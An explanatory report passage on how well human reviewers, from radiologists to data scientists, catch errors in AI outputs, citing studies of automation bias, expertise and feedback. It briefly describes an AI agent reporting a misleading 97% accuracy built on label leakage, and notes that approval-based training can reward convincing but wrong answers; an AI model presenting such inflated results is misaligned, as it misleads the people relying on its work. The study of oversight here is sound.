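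### Confidence without accuracy

People can become more confident without learning much. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, partly because correct and mistaken intuitions can feel the same.

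Experience seems to increase overconfidence in some settings. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* used a realistic simulation in which nurses and student nurses assessed patients' risk. It found that experienced nurses were generally overconfident, while students tended to be underconfident. Because overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, the experienced nurses' lead over the students in confidence was larger than any lead in accuracy.

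Accuracy often improves little with years of experience. In pooled studies of thousands of psychologists and other mental health clinicians, the benefit of experience and education was about 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations, which is very small. *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* found that doctors with more years in practice performed worse on every outcome measured in 32 of 62 evaluations, and better on every outcome in only one. Older doctors trained when standards were different, which may partly explain this result, so it doesn't prove that individual doctors get worse.

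Some of the evidence favours experience. *Years of Clinical Experience and Therapist Professional Development* (2018), a review of research on therapists, links longer experience with better clinical judgement as well as greater confidence. None of this research directly compares people who practised with and without feedback, so a lack of feedback is a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the gap between confidence and accuracy. An organisation that picks its reviewers by seniority, or by how sure they sound, is still taking a risk unless it also tests them.

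### Learning to review a model

Reviewing model outputs often fails the feedback condition. A colleague may object when a reviewer rejects a correct output, but usually nothing happens when the reviewer approves a wrong one. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that a diagnostic error may never come to light, and that doctors often don't learn what happened to patients who have moved on to other doctors. The reviewer in the earlier example fixed 30 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and approved the other 20. If the reviewer later hears about one in ten of those, they learn of two mistakes in 1,000 decisions and may well conclude that they hardly ever miss anything.

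Overruling the model can be just as uninformative. If a bank employee turns down a loan the model recommended, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it. If a doctor treats a condition the patient never had, the patient's recovery can look like proof that the diagnosis was right. A reviewer in a wicked environment can work for years without discovering that their correction rate is low or their wrongful override rate is high.

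Some kinds of review provide better feedback than others. A programmer who approves code written by a model may see it fail a test within minutes, but a security flaw in the same code could stay hidden for years. The programmer would probably become good at catching the errors that tests reveal but learn much less about security flaws. The programmer would then have fractionated expertise within a single task and might not notice its limits.

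Whether the regularities are stable depends on what the reviewer has learned. A collapsed lung looks the same on an X-ray whichever model wrote the draft, so knowledge of the subject remains useful when the model changes, provided the reviewer still gets enough practice to keep it. Knowledge of where the model tends to be right or wrong is less likely to last. A reviewer may have learned that the model mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs, or that it is usually right about fractures. If the developer replaces the model, both beliefs may be out of date, and a hospital may not even tell its doctors that the software has changed. The reviewer could then reject correct answers because the old model often got similar cases wrong, and approve new kinds of error where the old model was reliable. Hogarth and colleagues' personnel manager makes the same mistake with the university's graduates.

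Replacing the model also limits how many errors a reviewer can learn from. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a week sees 2,600 in six months. At an error rate of 5%, 130 of those contain mistakes of many kinds, and the reviewer finds out the truth about only some of them. If a better model has an error rate of 1%, the number falls to 26. A new version may share many of its predecessor's weaknesses, and then some of what the reviewer learned will still apply, but they can't know which parts without checking.

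Organisations can arrange feedback themselves. Hogarth and colleagues suggest creating kind environments on purpose, and in their experiments people judged probabilities quite accurately after watching the outcomes of a simulated process one by one. A hospital could run its current model on old X-rays whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed, ask radiologists to review the drafts, and show them the right answer after each one. If a teacher chose cases to suit each radiologist's weaknesses and let them try again, this would come close to deliberate practice in Ericsson's strict sense. The hospital would have to produce new drafts from the same X-rays whenever it changed the model. It would also need to include plenty of correct drafts, because radiologists who practised only on wrong ones would learn to overrule the model too often.

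## How an experienced reviewer notices a wrong output

To catch an error, a reviewer usually forms an expectation of what a correct output would look like, senses that this one doesn't match, works out which part is wrong, checks that part and decides what to do. These steps often overlap, and a reviewer can fail at any of them.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its employees are likely to resign. It has data on their working hours, meetings and emails, but no record of who has left in the past. A model writes this analysis:

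> We classed employees as likely leavers if they often worked in the evening and rarely met their manager. We then trained a program to find likely leavers from their working patterns. It found 97% of them, with very few false alarms. Evening work and meetings with the manager were the strongest predictors. We recommend that managers meet more often with staff who work late.

The model invented a rule for who counted as a likely leaver, and the program then learned that rule from the same data. Data scientists call this label leakage. The 97% measures only how well the program recovered the rule, not how well it predicts who will resign.

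A novice could easily approve this. The score is high and the advice seems harmless. The predictors also make sense, since tired people with distant managers probably do resign more often. Reading it more slowly might not help, because no single sentence looks wrong.

### Forming an expectation

An experienced data analyst starts with some idea of what a believable answer looks like. People resign for reasons that don't show up in a calendar, such as a better offer or a partner's new job, so the analyst would expect any program to miss many resignations. The analyst also knows that this kind of work often goes wrong in defining what to predict. Finally, the analyst expects a comparison with people who actually left, and a novice who doesn't know to expect one can't notice that it is missing.

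Reviewers probably notice errors more easily if they form an expectation of the output before seeing it. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. One data scientist said he would have known immediately what to look at in the agent's work if he had explored the data himself. He warned that "if you start with the AI, you keep relying on it". A radiologist who opens a finished draft before looking at the X-ray risks relying on the draft in the same way.

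Klein's research on fire commanders helps to explain where expectations come from. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. At 127 of 156 decision points, they found that the commander had recognised the kind of fire and acted on the plan that came to mind. They called this the recognition-primed decision model. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) explains that people usually match a situation to a prototype built from many cases, rather than to one case they remember. The prototype includes cues to watch and expectations about what will happen next. For example, one commander directed water at what he took to be the base of a fire and watched for the white smoke that appears when a fire is going out.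 After about 30 seconds without any, he began to worry that he didn't know where the base was.

### Sensing a mismatch

In another of these incidents, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on a fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot but also very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to the mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

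The firefighter knew that something was wrong before he knew what it was. An analyst may have a similar reaction to the 97%, which is suspiciously good. But the story is only weak evidence. The researchers found just three decisions that began with a mismatch, and they relied on what people remembered, often months later. They also chose incidents that had demanded expertise, so they would have heard less about hunches that turned out to be wrong.

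Experiments with medical images provide better evidence, because the researchers know which images are abnormal. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Evans and colleagues showed mammograms to radiologists and novices for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Only the radiologists could tell normal from abnormal images better than chance. Their sensitivity (d′, where 0 is chance) was about 0.7 for the shortest glimpse and up to 1 for the longest. If half the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer, those scores correspond to being right about 64% and 69% of the time. When the radiologists had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breast after seeing a mammogram for half a second, they did no better than guessing.

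Experience seems to be essential for this rapid impression. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people stayed at chance even with unlimited viewing time. The impression also doesn't always depend on a visible tumour. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, by Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), 23 radiologists viewed earlier scans of women who later developed cancer and picked up something abnormal before there were clear signs of the disease. In another experiment, reported in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, breast-screening radiologists could both detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that there may be two kinds of rapid impression, one that comes from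 a particular spot and guides the eyes there, and one that comes from the texture of the whole image. That would help explain why the findings on location conflict.

A quick impression is not reliable enough to act on alone. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second judgements of the same images on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough across the two occasions to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

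Suppose a reviewer's hunches about text matched the radiologists' best scores, with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer. Among 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the reviewer would flag about 35 of the errors but also about 293 correct outputs, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false. Such a hunch is a reason to look again, but a reviewer who overruled the model because of it would do far more harm than good.

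### Locating, checking and deciding

When something seems wrong, an expert can think of possible causes. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes how commanders build a story to explain events that violate their expectations, then replace it if new evidence doesn't fit. An analyst who distrusts the 97% might wonder whether the model tested the program on the same employees the program had learned from, whether the data include something the company records only after a person resigns, or whether the definition of a leaver was based on the same data used to predict who leaves. Each explanation gives the analyst a specific part of the analysis to check, while a novice who also felt that 97% was too good would have trouble knowing where to look.

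The first sentence of the analysis supports the last explanation, and the expert can test it by replacing the model's rule with an absurd one and retraining the program. The new rule might class people as likely leavers if they send many emails on Mondays and make few calls. If the program finds these people about as reliably as before, the high score has nothing to do with resignation. Checks like this also keep the false alarm rate down, because an expert's first suspicion is often wrong.

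The expert still has to decide what to change. Deleting only the 97% figure would leave the advice to managers, which rests on the same circular reasoning. They could instead ask the personnel department for records of who actually left, or keep the program as a demonstration and remove every claim about resignations. Some reviewers notice the error and still let it through.

### Professionals working with a data-science agent

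Real experts often don't do what the expert in the example does. Ma and colleagues gave 20 participants a very similar task, which a large software company had used to assess job applicants. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicted which employees would leave, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions warned them that the data did not record who had left. The researchers had already found that giving the agent these instructions and accepting its first attempt produced a prototype with label leakage and a reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

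The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, five of each. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices based on their answers about years of experience, how often they used data-science skills and how confident they were. These answers reflect experience more than skill.

Ten of the 12 novices let the agent decide how to build the prototype, compared with three of the eight experts. Experts more often explored the data first, broke the problem into parts and told the agent which method to use. Four participants, all experts, challenged the agent's work when they reviewed it. Some novices asked the agent to check itself instead. One had several agents criticise each other, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work with label leakage that they hadn't noticed.

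People who left the agent to build the prototype completed 68% of the required work on average, while those who directed the work themselves completed 27%. But people who stayed more involved understood the result much better. When the researchers asked what the prototype predicted and how it worked, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Three of the eight experts scored zero, after leaving nearly everything to the agent. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, although the results were no better.

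Experts scored only slightly higher than novices on whether their work was valid, 59% against 50%. Of the 15 people who got as far as training a program, 11 (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices) handed in work with label leakage. None of the 11 noticed, which is partly to be expected, since anyone who noticed could have fixed it. But only two participants, both experienced data scientists, showed that they had recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. Experience may be necessary for catching this error, but it isn't sufficient, at least when people have half an hour and a result that looks finished. With so few people, the difference between experts and novices could also be due to chance.

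The participants then worked without AI for another 30 minutes, correcting a plan and criticising a finished analysis of who used an AI tool at work. The researchers had planted eight flaws, five in both documents and three only in the analysis.

| Planted flaw | People who caught it in either document (of 20) | In the finished analysis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Data left out people who never used the tool | 14 | 5 |
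| Only one measure of use | 12 | 8 |
| Only one way of grouping employees | 12 | 9 |
| Unsuitable chart | 8 | 4 |
| Arbitrary cut-off treated as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Chart scale that exaggerated tiny differences | 3 | 3 |
| Code that didn't do what the text claimed | 0 | 0 |
| Write-up that never mentioned the result was close to zero | 0 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues point out that people could find the first five flaws by reading the text, but had to compare a claim with its evidence to find the last three. The overall counts exaggerate the difference, because people had two chances to find the first five. A gap remains in the finished analysis alone, where two to nine people found each of the first five flaws and at most three found each of the others. In the last case, the correlations were about −0.005, which means no relationship, but the text explained only what a high or negative correlation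 would have meant. None of the eight experts caught this. They surely knew how to read a correlation, so they probably didn't compare the number with the text.

### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

People should find errors most easily in a subject they know better than almost anyone else. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied scientists judging answers about papers they had written. Two scientists first asked 68 questions of a system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that was already old, and commented on the answers. The scientists and a model developer then labelled the problems described in the comments. Of the 49 different labels, 20 were shared, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 came only from the developer.

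The scientists used labels that the developer did not, for incorrect notation, vagueness, self-contradiction and small omissions that made an answer misleading. Only the developer had labels for invented tables, references to the wrong equation and information missed from a table. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it, but left out the main early test. The scientist saw this as an error in the order of events, while the developer noted only that important details were missing.

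These differences don't show that the developer or the scientists, working alone, would have missed the errors that only the other labelled. The developer was labelling the scientists' comments, so the labels partly reflect how each of them prefers to describe a problem. The scientists' labels also included "accurate" and "thorough", which aren't errors.

The researchers grouped the labels into a schema, a list of error types, and tested it with ten more scientists, who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Without seeing the list, all ten noticed answers that misinterpreted their papers, and eight noticed answers that missed the main point. They often used their knowledge of the field to catch errors that sounded reasonable. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic was, the system described a device that changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion.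 These are all real processes, but the device depends on diffraction, which the answer left out. The same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got a mostly accurate description of their properties and uses. A reader without a clear idea of what the answer should contain might not have noticed that it did not explain how they are made.

### Why a model's errors are hard to see

People who don't understand a subject often misuse its terms or stay vague where a specialist would give details, and an experienced reader learns to slow down at those points. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so a wrong passage can have the same correct terms and confident tone as a right one. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, the system was asked about BVI noise, a sound that helicopter blades make. It expanded "BVI" to "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction"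 and built a consistent but wrong explanation on that mistake. Training a model on people's approval can make such errors harder to notice, because it rewards convincing answers whether or not they are right.

A reviewer also uses one part of a person's work to judge the rest. If a colleague has handled the difficult statistics correctly, they probably haven't made a basic mistake in defining what they were measuring. That inference is less safe with a model. In the analysis of resignations, the program may have run perfectly and the testing may have been careful, but the result was useless because the definition in the first sentence was wrong.

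Agents also make review harder by producing a lot of work at once. One software engineer in Ma and colleagues' study found it hard to understand a large block of new code, let alone fix its mistakes. People who do the work themselves form expectations at every stage, but a reviewer of finished work has to reconstruct those expectations afterwards.

### Errors the expert isn't looking for

Expectations help people find some errors and hide others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look through chest CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked straight at the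 gorilla, which was dark while the nodules were bright.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, explain that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for, so a dark gorilla among bright nodules is particularly hard to notice. A gorilla is also not a disease, so the experiment doesn't show that the radiologists were bad at their jobs. But people miss real abnormalities in a similar way. In one study that Hults and colleagues describe, radiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two others who knew to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Beth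 Orenstein reports in Radiology Today that Drew's later research also found that experienced radiologists missed one abnormality while looking for another.

It is unclear whether experience helps people notice things they truly don't expect. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. But police officers learn to watch for guns, so the experienced officers may have half expected one. Hults and colleagues found mixed results elsewhere, mostly from small studies, and many of the medical experiments didn't properly establish that the object was unexpected. They suggest that experience might help mainly by making more things expected. If so, an experienced reviewer's advantage should be largest for familiar kinds of error and smallest for those no human colleague ever made.

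Even a reviewer who notices a clue may explain it away. Klein examined 25 poor decisions in a database and found that lack of experience was by far the most common reason for them. In some, however, the person had all the necessary information but found an innocent explanation for each clue. An analyst could do this with the resignation figures by assuming that the company is unusually predictable, or that the personnel department supplied the definition of a leaver. Either could be true, but the analyst would need to check before approving the analysis.

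### Knowing the field and knowing how models fail

A reviewer can know a subject thoroughly without knowing how models tend to get it wrong. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, for example, the system often invented parts of references, such as authors, journals or page numbers, but only one of the ten scientists noticed this unprompted. The scientists carefully checked the numbers and technical terms, where they expected mistakes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists didn't know models invent references, and that checking references takes too long.

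The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema. Using it, between five and eight of the scientists found invented citation details (the paper's text and results table give different numbers). The checklist made much less difference to errors of interpretation, which the scientists had already found without it. It probably helped with the citation errors by drawing their attention to a type of error they hadn't thought to look for, although they were also reading the answers for a second time. The researchers didn't count false alarms, and the scientists found it tiring to answer so many questions.

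Some knowledge of how models fail is easy to pass on. A novice can immediately follow the instruction "Check that the references exist". But "Check where the labels came from" helps only someone who knows enough data science to understand why labels taken from the input data would be a problem. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could compare references with library databases, which would leave the scientists more time to judge whether an answer reflected a correct understanding of the paper.

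## Experiments comparing experienced and inexperienced reviewers

A reviewer who knows what a right output should look like ought to catch more errors than a novice. Experimenters usually test this by giving experienced and inexperienced people the same cases, each with an AI suggestion, and making some of the suggestions wrong. They then compare how often each group still reaches the right answer. Experienced people do much better in some of these experiments and no better in others.

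### A large advantage on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide what doctors do next. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced group had been working for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

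The last two columns of the table, calculated from the experiment's results, show how accurate each group would be overall if the model were wrong 30% or 2% of the time.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Overall if e = 30% | Overall if e = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
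| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 81.6% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced were only five percentage points ahead of the inexperienced, so the advantage doesn't seem to build up steadily over a career. Moderate experience did help when the AI suggested too serious a category. The researchers measured how far such suggestions shifted people's ratings, and the inexperienced scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

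How much this advantage is worth depends on how often the model is wrong. Overall accuracy is

(1 − e) × accuracy with right suggestions + e × accuracy with wrong suggestions

At an error rate of 30%, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5, or 71.3%, for the very experienced and 61.7% for the inexperienced, a difference of about 9.5 points. At an error rate of 2%, the difference is about 3 points. Only half a point of that comes from the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The rest comes from a small difference in accuracy on those with right suggestions, which could easily be due to chance, because accuracy varied much more than that within the inexperienced group.

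The calculation assumes that each group's two accuracy rates stay fixed when the model improves. The rates may change, since people who rarely find an error may look less carefully.

In the same figures, the very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions (c) and overrode 17.7% of correct ones (w), while the inexperienced corrected 19.8% and overrode 20.3%. If 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced would barely improve on the 70% accuracy of the suggestions alone, and the inexperienced would lower it considerably. This measure is a little harsh, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories, and not every such disagreement would harm a patient.

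Dratsch and colleagues don't report how the radiologists did on the same mammograms without AI suggestions, so the very experienced ones may have been better at resisting the AI or simply better at reading mammograms.

### An advantage that was there already

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did measure unaided accuracy. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that appeared to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

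| Clinical experience | 18 photographs with right suggestions: alone, then with AI | Three photographs with wrong suggestions: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69%, then 83% | 35%, then 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64%, then 81% | 40%, then 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71%, then 87% | 56%, then 36% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students, much as in the mammography experiment. But they were 21 percentage points ahead on those three photographs before they saw the suggestions, and 19 points ahead afterwards. The wrong suggestions lowered the doctors' accuracy by 20 points and the students' by 18, so although the doctors knew more about eardrums, by this measure they were no better at resisting the AI.

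Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI misled less experienced people more often. The relative losses give this some support, because the students lost about half of their unaided accuracy on these three photographs and the most experienced doctors lost about a third. But the two groups lost almost the same number of percentage points, which is the better measure of how many extra errors the AI will cause. Either comparison could have come out differently with three other photographs.

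### Trainees, clinicians and writers

The clearest case of experienced people resisting an AI comes from the simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten trainees were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to one of two sets, so that nobody saw the same case twice.

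The junior trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones, while the senior trainees did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. The difference mattered most when the patient had cancer, where misleading estimates cut the junior trainees' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior trainees could usually tell that something was wrong, giving sound estimates a median rating of 5 and misleading ones a 1, while the junior trainees' median ratings were 4 and 3.

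The same cases appeared with both sound and misleading estimates, so the misleading ones can't have been paired with harder cases. But nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so some of the junior trainees' 32-point drop may reflect help from the sound estimates rather than harm from the misleading ones. The misleading estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so anyone who knew the subject could spot them fairly easily. The descriptions already listed what the scans showed, so the trainees didn't need to interpret the scans themselves.

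*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast, but from only ten decisions. Each of 21 people, about half of whom had completed their medical training, read four children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, the people still in training were right in none of their four decisions, while the trained clinicians were right in four of six.

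Six of those ten decisions concerned the same child, whose record still contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. When other participants read that record without the software, the pattern reversed, and three of the four trainees were right but neither of the two trained clinicians was. Leroy and colleagues also found that trained clinicians did worse than trainees when the software was right, and suggest that experience can make people too sceptical. But the trained clinicians made nine right decisions out of 16 and the trainees made 11 out of 16, a difference too small to support that conclusion.

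Lack of experience can also lead people to spoil good work. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) studied 78 staff at IG Group, a British financial technology company, who had to outline an article for the company's website and then write it. They were web analysts, who regularly write such articles, marketing specialists, and technology staff (data scientists and software developers). The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's generative AI tools. With these tools, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality. The marketing specialists also wrote articles as good as the web analysts', but the technology staff's articles were worse.

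Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, explain that the technology staff often made the AI's text worse by editing it. (Bojinov also worked on the experiment.) They cut calls to action, which they thought unnecessary, and made articles too short to do well in search engines. One deleted long passages because he preferred "articles that are clear and direct", which would be good advice for technical documentation. In review terms, these people had a high wrongful override rate because they didn't know which parts of the draft were good. The experiment compared people from different occupations, though, so it can't show what extra years in the same occupation would add.

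### Experiments in which experience makes little difference

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Ten studies examined whether people followed the AI's advice. Experts did so less often than non-experts in five of them, and the other five found no clear relationship. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

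These counts can't settle whether experience helps people catch errors. Experts may gain less from AI because they already know most of the answers, and following the AI less often is an improvement only if the AI is wrong in those cases. Jackson and colleagues also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, because results from so few people are unlikely to apply more widely. That rule excludes the mammography experiment, the study of trainee radiologists and the autism study, three of the studies in which experience seemed to help most.

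Jackson and colleagues list nine studies as showing similar benefits, including a large experiment on chest X-rays. The 140 radiologists in that experiment estimated the probability of 15 findings, with and without predictions from a real model. The researchers divided them by whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics predicted how much the model helped. When the researchers used all three to predict who would benefit more, the two resulting groups improved by 0.09 and 0.07 points on a 100-point scale of error, a difference that was not statistically significant.

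The researchers also examined whether radiologists' skill, measured by their accuracy without the model, was related to how much they gained from it. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases will probably do better the next time, with or without AI, so weak performers can seem to gain from the AI when only their luck has changed. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, the less accurate radiologists appeared to gain more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Radiologists who were more accurate alone still tended to be more accurate with the model.

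This conflicts with the mammography results less than it might seem to. The chest X-ray researchers asked who gained most from the model overall, not who caught its errors. When a prediction was more than 80 points from the truth, it made the radiologists' estimates worse by about 17 points. But only 371 estimates involved errors that large, compared with about 176,000 for which the model was within 20 points of the truth. Even a large effect of experience on those 371 estimates would hardly show in the average.

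Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. After each answer, they saw an AI suggestion and could change their minds. Five of the suggestions were wrong. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience improved from 63.5% to 64.3%, and more experienced dermatologists improved from 64.1% to 65.2%. The difference in improvement was not significant.

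The two groups were almost equally accurate before they saw any suggestion, so the extra years of experience had added little skill at this task. The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. They switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up the right answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and the AI was wrong.

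Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less. As a result, they were less likely to follow it both when it was wrong and when it was right. Both effects were tiny, at about a tenth of a percentage point per year of experience. In signal detection terms, the more experienced dermatologists seem to have been more suspicious of the AI rather than better at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

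Vinas and colleagues tested whether being a doctor helps people catch AI errors. In their experiments, doctors treated patients with an invented disease and believed the AI's false labels much as internet volunteers had in the team's earlier study. In the first experiment, they did so regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was or what they thought of AI in general. Because the volunteers came from a separate study, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for doctors.

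Because the disease was invented, the doctors couldn't draw on their medical knowledge, and spotting the false labels was more like a researcher's work than a family doctor's. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might do better, but they did not test this. The experiments therefore show that a medical career doesn't make people generally good at learning from evidence against an AI.

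### Experts who reject right advice

Experienced reviewers may also be too reluctant to accept help. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, four experts and 18 other doctors checked videos of the gullet for early signs of cancer. The published counts cover 1,034 decisions, each made once without AI and once with it.

| First answer and AI suggestion | Outcome with AI | Experts | Other doctors |
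|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | changed to the right answer | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | changed to a wrong answer | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Doctor right, AI right | changed to a wrong answer | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |

The AI's mistakes misled the experts as often as the other doctors, and the experts made less use of its correct suggestions. The experts' accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%, while the other doctors' rose from about 68% to 75%.

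The researchers emphasise the last row of the table, and report that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was also right (p = 0.042). That p-value comes from comparing the decisions that doctors changed after a right suggestion. Five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with six of the other doctors' 76. An exact test, which is better suited to small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Treating the changes for the worse as rejections of the AI is also strange, since the AI had agreed with the doctor's first answer. The doctors may have changed their minds when they watched the video again.

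The 41 cases in which an expert kept a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion from the AI are better examples. When the researchers interviewed the doctors afterwards, many couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI and said that it "did not feel right". Here the feeling was a false alarm, but four experts are too few to show whether experts have more false alarms than other doctors.

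### Why the results disagree

One reason is that "experienced" means something different in each study: more than 15 years of practice, more than five years, a finished medical degree or a completed rotation. These are all proxies for skill, and some are poor. Among the dermatologists, the more experienced group was less than one point more accurate without AI, and among the doctors looking for early cancer, the experts were less than four points ahead. We shouldn't expect people who are barely better at a task to catch many more errors in it. The senior trainees, by contrast, had recent training in the exact subject they were reviewing, which may explain their results better than their two or three extra years do.

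Many experiments also don't separate unaided accuracy from resistance to advice. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 cases, of which a novice working alone would get 40 right and an expert 70. If the model's wrong suggestions make each of them abandon half of their right answers, the novice finishes with 20 and the expert with 35. The expert looks more resistant but has been misled just as easily. Patients benefit from the 15 extra right answers whatever the reason for them, but a hospital that wants to improve its reviewers needs to know whether they lack knowledge of the subject or caution towards the AI, because the two require different training.

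How noticeable the planted errors are also matters. Novices will catch obvious errors and experts will miss very subtle ones, so experience should help most in between, where noticing the error takes knowledge that only the expert has. The misleading risk estimates probably fell in that range for the trainees. Küper and colleagues chose at random which lesions the AI would misjudge, without considering how difficult they were. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, the three wrong suggestions happened to come with harder photographs, which people working alone got right 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Real models may also fail more often on hard cases, where reviewers' own judgment is least reliable.

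Twelve of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used a simulated AI, as did several of the experiments described here. Simulation lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, but real systems can fail in ways that researchers don't think to simulate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment with a commercial product. Ten people read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, and eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images less closely. But on healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% alone.

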